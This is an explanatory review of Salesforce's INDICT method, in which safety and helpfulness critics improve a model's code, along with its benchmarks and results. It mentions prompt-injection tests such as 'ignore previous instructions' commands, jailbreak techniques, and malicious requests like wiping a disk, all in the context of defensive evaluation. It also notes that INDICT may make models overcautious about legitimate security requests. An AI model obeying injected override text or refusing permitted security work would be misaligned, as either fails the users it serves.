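# INDICT: Salesforce's two-critic method for secure and helpful code generation

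## Insecure and malicious code from language models before INDICT

INDICT, short for Internal Dialogues of Critiques, is a method for getting a large language model to write secure and useful code. Hung Le, Yingbo Zhou, Caiming Xiong, Silvio Savarese and Doyen Sahoo of Salesforce Research published it in *INDICT* (2024) and presented it that December at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. One instance of the model, the actor, writes the code. Two other instances criticise it, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the actor then revises it. The method requires no extra training, but the model must follow instructions well enough to play these roles.

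### Insecure code and malicious requests

Le and colleagues wanted to reduce two kinds of failure, which have different causes and need different tests.

One problem is insecure code written in answer to an innocent request. Suppose a user asks for a small shopping-list program in C. The program asks how many items the list will have, reads the number and reserves enough memory for them. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar snippet as an illustration. The code doesn't check that the number is reasonable, so anyone running the program can make it claim an enormous amount of memory, and typing −1 makes the number wrap around to a huge positive one. The program works correctly with 12 items, so a user could easily miss the problem.

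The other failure is compliance with a malicious request. Meta's CyberSecEval, a family of security tests for language models, contains many such requests. For example, *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) includes a request to write and run Python code that formats the host machine's hard drive. Supplying such code is harmful even if the code itself has no flaws.

The code alone often does not show which situation one is in. Le and colleagues take their example from the first CyberSecEval paper, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), which discusses a script that encrypts a home directory. Someone might want the script to protect their own files, while a criminal might want it for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Because the difference lies in the intent, Bhatt and colleagues built their test of attack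 assistance around openly malicious requests. A scanner that looks for programming flaws would pass well-written ransomware, and training a model to refuse attackers would not lead it to refuse the shopping list request. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code prompts, also separates the two problems by including CyberSecEval's attack requests and leaving out its insecure-coding tests.

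The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue hosted by the American non-profit MITRE, provides a shared vocabulary for insecure code. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Each type of weakness has a name and an arbitrary number. CWE-798, for instance, is the use of hard-coded credentials, such as a password in the source code that an administrator cannot change. The entries form a tree from broad categories to specific variants, so a single mistake can match several entries. Pearce and colleagues match the few lines of the shopping-list program to CWE-20 (improper input validation), CWE-789 (memory allocation with an excessive size) and CWE-190 (integer wraparound), among others. The lead example in the INDICT paper is CWE-78, in which a program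 fails to neutralise text before using it in an operating-system command.

Le and colleagues also rely on Pearce and colleagues to gauge how common the problem was. That team wrote 89 unfinished programs and had GitHub's coding assistant Copilot complete them, which produced 1,689 programs. They checked these with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known flaws, and by hand where CodeQL could not. About 40% were vulnerable. This figure dates from Copilot's technical preview in August 2021, and it does not estimate the failure rate in everyday use, because the team chose situations in which a naive answer could easily contain a serious weakness. But they checked each program only for the one weakness its scenario targeted, so they may have missed others. They did not check whether the programs worked.

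At the end of 2023, a broader study still showed little improvement. Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, all since superseded, and found vulnerable code in 30% of cases on average. The models complied with just over half of the requests for help with cyberattacks. Models that were better at coding tended to write more insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues speculate that this may be because a model that learns more from its training data also learns more of the insecure practices in it.

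### Remedies available by mid-2024

The most direct remedy was fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller, carefully chosen dataset. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, a method from ETH Zurich that uses pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. Training concentrates on the parts of the code that matter for security, making the model more likely to produce the secure version and less likely to produce the insecure one. The pairs were mixed with ordinary instruction data so that the model would remain useful for other tasks. Across six models, between 59% and 70% of generated programs were secure after ordinary instruction tuning, compared with around 90% after SafeCoder. Programming ability fell only slightly. Code Llama 7B went from solving 36.8% of a standard set of Python problems on the first try to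 solving 35.9%.

The Salesforce team thought the main thing missing was affordable data. In its *INDICT* announcement, Salesforce argues that fine-tuning for code security is expensive because building the datasets requires programmers with cybersecurity experience. SafeCoder only partly supports this. For SafeCoder, He and colleagues automated the collection with keyword filters, CodeQL and GPT-4, so they did not need experts to label each pair. But they got only 465 usable examples from more than 145 million code changes on GitHub, which suggests that good data is scarce.

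Le and colleagues' second objection is that fine-tuning alone does not hold up against prompts that attackers keep optimising. SafeCoder offers little protection against such prompts, since its security data concerns flawed code rather than malicious requests. However, the INDICT paper argues against SafeCoder without comparing the two methods experimentally, which Le and colleagues attribute to limited computing resources and, in part, unreleased model files.

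A less demanding approach was to have the model correct its own work without retraining it. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a program, explains it in plain language, and compares the explanation and any test results with the task. It then revises the program until the feedback is favourable or it runs out of turns. This raised accuracy by up to 12% on tasks with unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for a given input. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added a memory. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. This system reached 91% on HumanEval, a benchmark of Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

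These loops aim to produce working code and do not consider security. The shopping-list program would pass a unit test with a sensible number of items, so the loop would stop without fixing the weakness. Le and colleagues also point out that feedback from running the code comes too late if the code deletes a data directory or changes who has access to privileged accounts. They therefore have the critics comment both before and after the code runs.

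Early evidence suggested that asking a model to fix security problems in its code often fails. In a 2023 test of ChatGPT by Khoury and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, the code fell below minimal security standards in 16 of 21 cases. ChatGPT corrected only 7 of those after further prompting.

The third option was a system of several cooperating models. In *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), instances of a language model take on roles and work through a task by talking to each other, with little human guidance. INDICT's critics converse in a similar way. Le and colleagues found that CAMEL paid no attention to security and used no feedback from running the code. They doubted that adding a few security instructions to such a system would be enough, and they tested this in their evaluation.

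Le and colleagues summarise all these comparisons in a table of six features, which shows INDICT as the only method with all six. Since they also chose the features, the table is better read as a list of design goals than as evidence that INDICT works better.

Le and colleagues' own earlier systems had the same gap. *CodeRL* (2022) trained a model by reinforcement learning, using unit-test results as the reward and a second model, the critic, to predict errors. *CodeChain* (2023) used prompting instead of training. The model writes programs in modules and reuses a representative selection of them in each round of revision. The group's conference slides classify both as systems for functional correctness and INDICT as the one for security. INDICT combines two of the group's earlier ideas, a critic and revision without training, and applies them to security. The slides also list a successor,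 CodeTree, which explores alternative solutions by tree search and was published at NAACL 2025, a language-processing conference, according to *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025).

### How the 2024 paper measured safety and helpfulness

The safety score in the INDICT paper is a percentage of outputs, but how an output qualifies depends on the type of task.

On ordinary coding tasks, an output counts as safe if CyberSecEval's Insecure Code Detector finds no insecure patterns in it. The detector is rule-based, with more than 180 patterns covering 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. Bhatt and colleagues also used it to create the test prompts. They ran it over open-source code and made two prompts from each insecure line it found. One contains the ten preceding lines for the model to continue, and the other is a plain-language instruction to write similar code.

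To test the detector, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 outputs per language by hand. When the detector flagged an output, it was right 96% of the time, but it caught only 79% of the insecure outputs. The researchers acknowledge that unusable code can score well on security, so they also reported how closely the text of each answer resembled the original code. This measure does not involve running the code.

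Another check comes from the INDICT paper itself. Le and colleagues also used a benchmark called CVS (Code Vulnerability and Security), which supplies a secure and an insecure solution to each problem. They ran the detector on these reference solutions:

| Reference solutions in CVS | Share the detector passed as safe |
| --- | --- |
| Labelled secure | 88.8% |
| Labelled insecure | 72.6% |

Nearly three quarters of the programs labeled insecure passed. In PHP, 93% of them passed, compared with 92% of those labeled secure. Some of the labels may be wrong, or the rules may miss the programs' weaknesses, and it isn't possible to tell which from the pass rates. Either way, a high safety score on CVS is weaker evidence of secure code than it sounds.

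For malicious requests, the safety score is the percentage of outputs that a judge model classifies as benign. The main test has 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories in MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Security professionals wrote fragments of requests, and a language model expanded combinations of them into more varied prompts. Two more tests come from CyberSecEval 2. One consists of requests to abuse a code interpreter, as in the hard-drive example. The other tests prompt injection, where the user's input includes text meant to override the application developer's instructions, such as a command to ignore a rule against revealing a password.

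Le and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge. It first reasons about the output against safety criteria, then gives a verdict. The procedure comes from Bhatt and colleagues, who had used two Llama-family models for their attack test. Bhatt and colleagues checked 465 responses by hand and found that 94% of those their version labeled harmful were harmful, and that it caught 84% of the harmful responses. Those figures may not apply to GPT-3.5.

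A model could also get a perfect safety score here by refusing everything. For CyberSecEval 2, Bhatt and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they look dangerous. They wrote a set of borderline but legitimate cybersecurity questions to measure it. The eight tasks in the INDICT paper do not include this test.

To score helpfulness, GPT-3.5 compares two answers to the same problem and picks the more helpful one. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested system wins, so 50 means parity with the reference answer. The reference is the output of Llama 2 7B on the CyberSecEval coding tasks, the secure solution on CVS, and the base model's own answer without critics in other experiments, so scores from different experiments are not directly comparable. Le and colleagues took sensible precautions,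 such as hiding the models' names, randomising the order of the answers and, where the task called for code, removing the surrounding text.

A preference vote does not test functional correctness, the usual standard in code generation, because that requires running the code. Chen and colleagues define a unit test as a set of inputs with their expected outputs, and say that a program P passes if P(i) = o for every pair of input i and output o. INDICT runs code to give its critics more information, but its helpfulness score is still based on which answer GPT-3.5 rates as better.

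An example from the conference slides shows how much the two standards can differ. The task is to write a Python function that builds the web address of a Gravatar, a profile picture linked to an email address, and the instructions explicitly call for hashing the email address with MD5. MD5 is an old function that turns text into a short fingerprint, and using it can count as CWE-328, the use of a weak hash. After a comment from the safety critic, the actor switched to the stronger SHA-256, which Le and colleagues present as a success. The revised function may well be more secure, and GPT-3.5 may prefer it, but it would fail any unit test based on the original instructions because SHA-256 produces a different fingerprint.

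## How INDICT works and what each part contributes

INDICT begins with an ordinary draft. The actor receives the task and writes an answer, just as it would in direct generation. A round of criticism and revision then runs as follows:

1. The safety critic reads the task and the draft, and comments on the draft's security and possible harm.
2. The helpfulness critic reads the same material plus the safety critic's comments, and assesses whether the draft does what the task asks.
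3. A summariser, which is another instance of the model, condenses the exchange into a few sentences.
4. The actor rewrites its answer with this critic summary in view.

The next round starts from the rewritten answer. Each critic can also look things up before its comments go to the summariser.

### The MD5 example

Le and colleagues illustrate a round with the Gravatar task. The actor's draft uses MD5, as the user asked. The safety critic notes that the draft checks the format of the email address, but also that MD5 is widely considered insecure and that the code does not clean its inputs properly. A search returns a passage on stronger alternatives, starting with SHA-256. The helpfulness critic finds that the draft has the key features, including the MD5 hashing, and its search returns advice on using MD5 for email addresses. After the summary, the actor switches to SHA-256 and adds features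 such as input validation. Le and colleagues rate the result both secure and helpful.

The task, the helpfulness critic and one of the two search results all favored MD5, but the safety critic's objection prevailed. Whether it should have depends on what the hash is for. MITRE's *CWE-328* defines a weak hash as one that lets an attacker reasonably work out the original input, find another input with the same hash, or find any two inputs that share a hash, and says that what counts as reasonable varies with the context. In a Gravatar address, the hash is a public label, and the most likely risk is that someone recovers the email address by hashing guesses until one matches. SHA-256 may not help much. MITRE notes that when a program hashes short passwords without first adding random text, attackers can use precomputed tables against SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, as well as against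 MD5. Guessable email addresses seem to have the same problem.

Le and colleagues report a failure on a similar task, in which the user wants a Java method that returns the MD5 hash of a password. The safety critic's objection is stronger here, since attackers do try to recover stolen passwords from their hashes. The actor's revision departed from the task, apparently by dropping MD5, and Le and colleagues rated it secure but unhelpful. It is hard to see why the same kind of departure counts as helpful in the Gravatar case.

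### The round in equations

Le and colleagues describe the critics and the actor as probability distributions over text. In slightly simplified notation, the equations for the two critiques and the revision are:

```
Cₛ(r) ~ p_σ( · | X, Y, Pₛ, I(r−1) )
Cₕ(r) ~ p_ω( · | X, Y, Pₕ, I(r−1) ⊕ Cₛ(r) )
Y′    ~ p_θ( · | X, Y, S(R) )
```

In each line, a model produces the text on the left given everything to the right of the vertical bar. The sign ~ means "drawn from", p is a model's probability distribution, and the dot stands for whatever text the model might write. The full equations describe one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so they also include the tokens already written.

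| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| σ, ω, θ | the models acting as safety critic, helpfulness critic and actor |
| X | the task, with any code the user supplied |
| Y, Y′ | the actor's current answer and its revised answer |
| Pₛ, Pₕ | the prompts that set the safety and helpfulness critics' roles |
| r, R | the number of the current exchange between the critics, and of the last one |
| Cₛ(r), Cₕ(r) | the safety and helpfulness critiques in exchange r |
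| I(r−1) | all critiques from the exchanges before r |
| ⊕ | joins one text to the end of another |
| S(R) | the critic summary after the last exchange |

Apart from the role prompts, the two critics' equations differ only in the term Cₛ(r), which gives the helpfulness critic the safety critique from the same exchange. The safety critic receives a reply in the next exchange. The actor's equation omits the critiques because the actor receives only a summary of them. The experiments also replace the critics' full history I(r−1) with a summary to save computation.

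### Two critics and a summariser

The critics get their roles entirely from prompts. Le and colleagues use the same base model for the actor and both critics, which keeps comparisons between models fair. It also means that a critic can get information the actor lacks only by using its tools.

Each critic is prompted to debate another critic with the opposite priorities. The safety critic must always put security and risk management above performance and correctness, and the helpfulness critic must do the reverse. Both must keep to a few sentences. The prompts read more like instructions to two opposing advocates than the collaboration Le and colleagues describe. The summariser, by contrast, must focus equally on security and helpfulness, judge whether the solution is completely correct and secure, and include as many of the critics' supporting facts as possible.

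Le and colleagues expected that a single critic covering both aims, though simpler, would lean towards one of them without a lot of work on fine-tuning or prompting. They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributes.

| Version of INDICT, with GPT-4o-mini | Safety | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
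| Full method | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| One critic for both aims | 87.3 | 76.4 |
| No critic summary | 87.9 | 72.2 |
| Material retrieved using the task description | 87.9 | 74.4 |
| Search results used directly as criticism | 85.5 | 72.7 |

Merging the two critics into one lowered safety by 3.6 points and helpfulness by 5.0. Le and colleagues suggest this is because training does not always teach a model to weigh security and helpfulness equally. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because one critic also produces less criticism per round than two.

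In their announcement of the method, Le and colleagues credit the dialogue between the critics with making the feedback more useful and balanced. The ablations support using two critics, but they don't show that the dialogue helps, because none of them tests two critics that cannot read each other's comments.

Removing the summary hurt helpfulness most, lowering it by 9.2 points, while safety fell by 3.0. In this version the actor received the whole dialogue. Le and colleagues think the actor probably struggled to pick out all the feedback from such a long text. Alternatively, the actor may have needed the summariser's balanced judgement, and without it had to resolve the two critics' disagreements itself. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because removing the summariser removes both the shortening and the judgement.

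### What the critics look up

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, and a critic that invents a vulnerability could make good code worse. Le and colleagues therefore have each critic check its comments against outside sources, in three steps:

- **Thought:** the critic writes an initial critique.
- **Action:** based on that critique, the critic writes a search query, optionally with a short piece of code.
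- **Observation:** the tools return their results.

The summariser then uses the thoughts and observations of both critics. In the Gravatar example, the safety critic's thought is that MD5 is insecure, and its observation is the passage recommending SHA-256.

The critics can take two kinds of action, code search and code review. A code search sends a text query, with or without a code snippet. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, the critic asks for best practice in handling exceptions (errors that interrupt a program) in Python and attaches a few lines that do this. A code review also runs the snippet and adds the result, such as an error message, to the query. The critics are prompted to write a snippet of only a few lines that does not depend on outside databases or custom libraries. The snippet may print values or check conditions, so a critic can write a small test to support its argument.

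Four tools support these actions: web search (mainly through Yahoo), Wikipedia, a code interpreter and GPT-3.5. Le and colleagues left out static analysers such as the Insecure Code Detector because they used that detector to score safety. They recommend adding static analysers in practice.

However, GPT-3.5 is both a tool for the critics and the judge of helpfulness. Le and colleagues limited the overlap by sending the tool only the critics' queries and code, not the original task instructions. GPT-3.5 might still give higher scores to answers shaped by its own advice, but this cannot have mattered much in the main test of the tools, because the tools barely changed the helpfulness scores.

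That test used a random 20% of CyberSecEval's coding and attack tasks. The safety score is the average across the two task types. Helpfulness is scored against the base model's own answer, so direct generation scores 50 by definition. Each cell gives safety first, then helpfulness.

| Base model | Direct generation | Critics without tools | Critics with tools | Change from tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
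| CodeLlama 7B | 56.3 / 50.0 | 64.9 / 61.4 | 65.3 / 62.1 | +0.4 / +0.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 59.1 / 50.0 | 78.0 / 59.0 | 78.8 / 60.3 | +0.8 / +1.3 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 56.7 / 50.0 | 68.8 / 63.4 | 73.8 / 63.1 | +5.0 / −0.3 |
| CommandR | 54.0 / 50.0 | 76.8 / 59.2 | 78.3 / 60.7 | +1.5 / +1.5 |

Tools clearly improved safety more than helpfulness only for CodeLlama 34B, although Le and colleagues draw that conclusion in general. For the other three models, tools added 0.4 to 1.5 points, and no more to safety than to helpfulness. Given the size of the benchmark, the sample must have contained a little under 1,000 prompts, so differences of about a point could easily be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the critics themselves, which raised safety by 8.6 to 22.8 points without any tools.

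The last two rows of the GPT-4o-mini table cover two variations in how the critics search. One version searched with the original task description instead of a query written by the critic. The other sent a stock question asking what was wrong with the solution's security or functionality, and used the result as the critique. Both did worse than the full method, and Le and colleagues found that the queries were often too vague to return anything useful. These results suggest that a well-aimed query is better than a vague one, but they don't show whether searching is better than not searching, because both versions still used outside sources.

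Even a critic's own search query can return irrelevant results. In one reported failure, the task was to write a PHP function that logs a user in with OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting access through another service. One search returned sensible advice on storing access tokens, but another returned a general description of web development. Le and colleagues rated the revised code helpful but still insecure, and blamed distracted critics and overly generic search results.

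### Criticism before and after the code runs

INDICT's critics give preemptive feedback before the code runs, to catch destructive code in time, and post-hoc feedback afterwards. According to Le and colleagues' conference slides, the critics comment on the draft, the actor revises it, an interpreter runs the revised code, the critics comment again, and the actor revises the code again.

Before the code runs, the critics can only use code search. Afterwards, they read the answer along with any error messages or test results, and they can use code review too. The dialogue carries over from the first stage to the second, and the post-hoc summary also covers the preemptive criticism, so the actor still receives the earlier security concerns when it is fixing an error.

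Preemptive feedback changes the code, but nothing in Le and colleagues' equations stops the code from running if the safety critic still objects. If the actor ignores or misunderstands the criticism, the dangerous program still runs. Le and colleagues recommend running code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, and this matters more than the preemptive stage might suggest.

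To measure what each stage contributes, they tested CommandR without tools, using different combinations of critics and stages. Direct generation scored 63.0 for safety and 50.0 for helpfulness. The other results, again with safety first, were:

| Critics used | Before execution only | After execution only | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety critic | 76.6 / 51.4 | 72.7 / 55.3 | 73.6 / 61.4 |
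| Helpfulness critic | 66.0 / 62.1 | 70.5 / 59.8 | 66.8 / 66.6 |
| Both critics | 78.1 / 59.8 | 71.3 / 72.0 | 81.8 / 68.9 |

With both critics, preemptive feedback was better for safety and post-hoc feedback was better for helpfulness. That makes sense, since an error message is good evidence of whether a program works but usually weak evidence of whether someone could attack it. Using both stages gave the highest safety score and the best average of the two scores, while post-hoc feedback alone gave the highest helpfulness score, 72.0. Adding the preemptive stage lowered helpfulness by 3.1 points and raised safety by 10.5 points, a trade most users would probably accept.

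The same table suggests that having two different critics helps beyond the extra criticism they produce. One critic working at both stages should produce about as much criticism as two critics working at one stage. Averaging safety and helpfulness, the single critics scored 67.5 and 66.7 when working at both stages, while the pair scored 68.9 when working only before execution and 71.6 when working only after it. The pair's advantage was therefore only one to five points. More criticism from the same critic did not reliably improve even the quality it focused on. The safety critic alone scored 3.0 points lower on safety when it worked at both stages than when it worked only before execution.

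These scores are not directly comparable with those in the tools test. CommandR's direct generation scored 63.0 for safety in this test and 54.0 in the tools test, and using both critics without tools also gave quite different results. Differences that large are another reason not to read much into gaps of a point or two.

### How many rounds

INDICT can in principle run for any number of rounds, with any number of exchanges between the critics in each. Because computing resources were limited, Le and colleagues used up to five rounds with one exchange per round. They preferred more rounds to longer discussions because more rounds give the critics a greater variety of code to examine. Each model instance generates one response of at most 2,048 tokens per step. On average, the whole process takes three to four times as long as direct generation.

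With this budget, the critics' dialogue is short. The helpfulness critic responds once to the safety critic, and then the actor revises the code. By the time the safety critic can reply, the code has changed, but the critic still has access to the earlier criticism because the context carries over between rounds.

Repeated attempts might improve the code even without critics, so Le and colleagues repeatedly showed two base models, CommandR and CodeLlama 13B, their previous answers and told them to produce a better one. The improvement was very small, while INDICT's scores rose substantially, so repetition alone does not explain the gains. A tougher comparison would have asked the models specifically for more secure code each time. Without tools, INDICT's scores levelled off sooner than those of the full method, perhaps because a critic that can't look anything up runs out of new things to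 point out.

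## The results Salesforce reported in 2024

Le and colleagues tested INDICT on eight tasks from five benchmarks. Six of the tasks involve code, and the other two were included to see whether the method also works on other kinds of tasks.

| Task | Benchmark | Prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding from instructions | CyberSecEval | 1,916 |
| Code autocompletion | CyberSecEval | 1,916 |
| Coding from instructions | CVS | 500 |
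| Help with cyberattacks | CyberSecEval | 1,000 |
| Abuse of a code interpreter | CyberSecEval 2 | 500 |
| Prompt injection | CyberSecEval 2 | 251 |
| Harmful requests of many kinds | HarmBench | 320, each in six versions |
| General problems | CAMEL | 100 |

Most of the experiments used CommandR, a Cohere model built to work with tools. Others used CodeLlama and Llama 3 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the results are a better guide to what the critics add than to how safe a current model would be.

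The paper gives no error bars because Le and colleagues considered repeated runs too expensive. Chance alone can move a score near 80% by about two points either way on 1,916 prompts, and by about five points on 251.

### Security of ordinary code

INDICT raised the average safety score on every coding test. Each cell below gives the score for direct generation, then the score with INDICT.

| Test and base model | Safety | Helpfulness |
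| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberSecEval instructions, CommandR | 68.2 → 81.0 | 51.0 → 55.3 |
| CyberSecEval autocompletion, CommandR | 78.4 → 87.2 | 49.7 → 67.2 |
| CVS, CommandR | 77.2 → 90.4 | 42.5 → 57.1 |
| CVS, Llama 3 8B | 81.8 → 92.6 | 47.4 → 62.4 |
| CVS, Llama 3 70B | 85.2 → 94.8 | 51.0 → 65.8 |

The 81.0 on instructions was the best result in the comparison, ahead of 69.9 for Llama 2 7B, the safest earlier model, and 59.9 for GPT-4. On autocompletion, however, Llama 2 7B scored 88.1 without critics, slightly more than CommandR did with them. Llama 2 7B was the smallest model in the comparison, so a high safety score doesn't require much skill at coding.

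These scores depend on the Insecure Code Detector, which Bhatt and colleagues designed to find risky coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities. It misses about a fifth of insecure outputs, but this doesn't necessarily exaggerate INDICT's improvement. If the detector's hand-checked error rates apply here, the true share of insecure answers on the instruction test would have fallen from about 39% to 23%, slightly more than the reported drop from 32% to 19%.

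That calculation assumes that the detector misses flaws in revised code as often as in first drafts. It would miss more if the critics pushed the actor towards insecure code that the detector's rules don't cover. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, in *Position*, raise this concern about the whole field, asking whether the measured gains come from real reasoning about security or the methods only hide vulnerabilities by matching patterns in the text of the code.

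The CVS results allow a partial check. The next table shows the detector's pass rate on the benchmark's reference solutions for each language, beside how much INDICT changed each model's safety score.

| Language | Labelled secure, passed | Labelled insecure, passed | CommandR | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C++ | 83% | 35% | +44 | +48 | +35 |
| C# | 93% | 63% | +10 | +11 | +11 |
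| Java | 86% | 84% | +3 | −1 | −7 |
| JavaScript | 90% | 88% | +11 | +4 | +10 |
| PHP | 92% | 93% | −2 | −8 | −1 |

C++ accounts for between two thirds and nine tenths of each model's average gain. It is also the language in which the detector best separates the two sets of solutions. This is good evidence that INDICT removes the C++ flaws that the detector can find. In Java, JavaScript and PHP, the detector passes both sets at almost the same rate, so a change in the safety score for those languages is very little evidence of a change in security. All three models with INDICT scored above the benchmark's own secure solutions, which averaged 88.8, but for the same reason this is little evidence that their code is more secure.

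### Helpfulness of ordinary code

On CyberSecEval's instructions, INDICT raised CommandR's helpfulness, measured as its win rate against Llama 2 7B's answers, by only 4.3 points, to 55.3. GPT-3.5 scored 61.6 and GPT-4 scored 70.6. CommandR's code with INDICT scored much better on the detector than GPT-4's, but the judge rated it less helpful.

The order was different on autocompletion, where CommandR with INDICT scored 67.2 and GPT-4 scored 60.0. GPT-3.5 scored 43.3, so the judge usually preferred the completions of Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. This is strange if the vote mainly reflects how well the code works.

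In two cases, CommandR's largest safety gains came with a loss of helpfulness:

- In Java, on CyberSecEval's instructions, safety rose from 58.1 to 86.3 while helpfulness fell from 46.6 to 41.9.
- In C++, on CVS, safety rose from 31 to 75 while helpfulness fell from 38 to 28.

Le and colleagues mention the C++ exception. For CyberSecEval they name JavaScript instead of Java, but their detailed results show a small rise in JavaScript. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since both Llama 3 models became safer and more helpful in C++. CommandR may have been more likely to remove a risky feature than to provide it safely.

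In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) examined four techniques other than INDICT. They found that the techniques often deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. In one example, only the import statements and the function's opening line were left, which passes any security scan because there is no working code to flag.

INDICT's evaluation has some protection against this, because an empty function should lose a vote on helpfulness. But a judge that only reads the code can overlook a smaller omission. Running the code would be a better test, but Dai and colleagues point out that CyberSecEval's reference solutions are fragments rather than complete programs, which makes it hard to write unit tests for them. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) also criticise the benchmark for unclear and impractical specifications, and an unclear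 specification can make it hard to tell whether an answer fulfils the task.

The judge also has weaknesses. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names and comments asserting that the code is correct made every model judge tested more favourable, in all five programming languages, even though these changes don't affect what a program does. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cites earlier evidence that redundant code can also sway a judge.

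This matters because INDICT tends to produce more elaborate programs, with separate functions and extra input checks. Some of these additions are real improvements, but others may only look like it. Le and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled the answers, but that doesn't help here. Removing the text around the code doesn't help either, because comments inside the code presumably stay.

GPT-3.5's double role as tool and judge is probably a smaller concern, since helpfulness rose almost as much without tools.

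### Malicious requests

The largest gains came on requests for help with attacks. The scores here are the percentage of outputs that the judge considered benign.

| Test | Base model | Direct generation | INDICT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with cyberattacks | CommandR | 19.8 | 72.8 |
| Help with cyberattacks | Llama 3 8B | 62.4 | 76.7 |
| Interpreter abuse | CommandR | 24.2 | 84.4 |
| Interpreter abuse | CodeLlama 13B | 86.2 | 92.0 |
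| Prompt injection | CommandR | 57.4 | 74.9 |
| Prompt injection | Llama 3 70B | 72.1 | 92.8 |
| HarmBench, average | CommandR | 23.6 | 51.5 |
| HarmBench, average | Llama 3 8B | 68.4 | 82.4 |
| HarmBench, average | Llama 3 70B | 67.8 | 79.5 |

In the most striking case, CommandR went along with about four in five requests for help with cyberattacks on its own, but about one in four with INDICT, where CommandR also served as the critics. The model could evidently recognise most of these requests as harmful when prompted to look for harm, but didn't do so when simply answering. A plain instruction to refuse harmful requests might have achieved some of the same effect with much less computation, but Le and colleagues don't report that comparison.

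INDICT may also have made the models refuse more legitimate requests, but none of the eight tasks would detect this. When Bhatt and colleagues tested models on borderline questions, several wrongly refused fewer than 15%, while CodeLlama 70B refused 70%. In the INDICT paper, CodeLlama 70B has the best prompt-injection score of any model without critics, 82.8.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that many of the attack prompts could be read as either safe or unsafe. They give the example of scanning a network's ports, which administrators do legitimately. Requests to discover machines on a network are among the more ambiguous prompts. Llama 3 8B's score in this category rose from 45 to 76, while its scores in the other four categories that Le and colleagues break out rose by 5 to 13 points. Part of the improvement may therefore be extra caution about requests that a security professional could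 reasonably make.

The models' helpfulness scores on ordinary coding tasks rose on average with INDICT. This is indirect evidence that it didn't make them refuse such tasks, since refusals would probably have lowered the scores. But these tasks don't look like attacks, so the scores can't show how INDICT treats requests from a penetration tester or someone studying malware.

The judge's accuracy is also uncertain, since Bhatt and colleagues' hand check did not cover GPT-3.5. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* adds that they gave no figure for how often human reviewers agreed with each other. Still, only an extremely poor judge would produce a gain of 50 or 60 points by mistake. The smaller gains, such as CodeLlama 13B's 5.8 points on interpreter abuse, are less certain.

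INDICT's protection against prompt injection varied by technique. With Llama 3 70B, it raised the score against commands to ignore previous instructions from 58.3 to 87.5, but it made no difference against persuasion or attacks that precede the request with many examples of a model complying. The 251 prompts cover fifteen techniques, so the score for a single technique may depend on a handful of prompts.

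HarmBench includes requests on subjects other than code, such as harassment and biological weapons. There was no program to run, so Le and colleagues left out the post-hoc stage. They tested 320 requests in their original form and in five disguised versions, which CommandR wrote using published attack methods. These methods include adding persuasive arguments and refining a prompt over several attempts. A classifier based on Llama 2 13B judged the answers. The critics did not use this classifier as a tool, so the HarmBench gains can't come from GPT-3.5 favouring its own advice.

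All three models improved on average, but CommandR with INDICT still gave a harmful answer almost half the time. For Llama 3 70B, the score against ready-made jailbreak texts fell from 90.9 to 90.0. Le and colleagues seem to have generated the disguised prompts once and used the same ones with and without INDICT. A real attacker could keep adjusting a prompt until it got past the critics. Le and colleagues objected that fine-tuning fails against prompts that attackers keep optimising, but this experiment doesn't show that INDICT does better.

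On CAMEL's general problems, GPT-3.5 ranked INDICT's answers above those of Llama 3 8B alone at least 70% of the time, for both safety and helpfulness. The scores dropped slightly after the fourth round.

### The claim of ten points for every model

The paper's abstract reports "+10% absolute improvements in all models". Taken as a statement about every test, this is wrong. Gains below ten points include:

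- CommandR's safety on autocompletion (8.8)
- CommandR's helpfulness on CyberSecEval's instructions (4.3)
- Llama 3 70B's safety on CVS (9.6)
- CodeLlama 13B's safety on interpreter abuse (5.8)

The claim holds if each base model's gains are averaged across the measures reported for it, since every average is above ten points. CodeLlama 7B's average is just above ten, with gains of 9.0 points for safety and 12.1 for helpfulness.

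### Comparison with other revision methods

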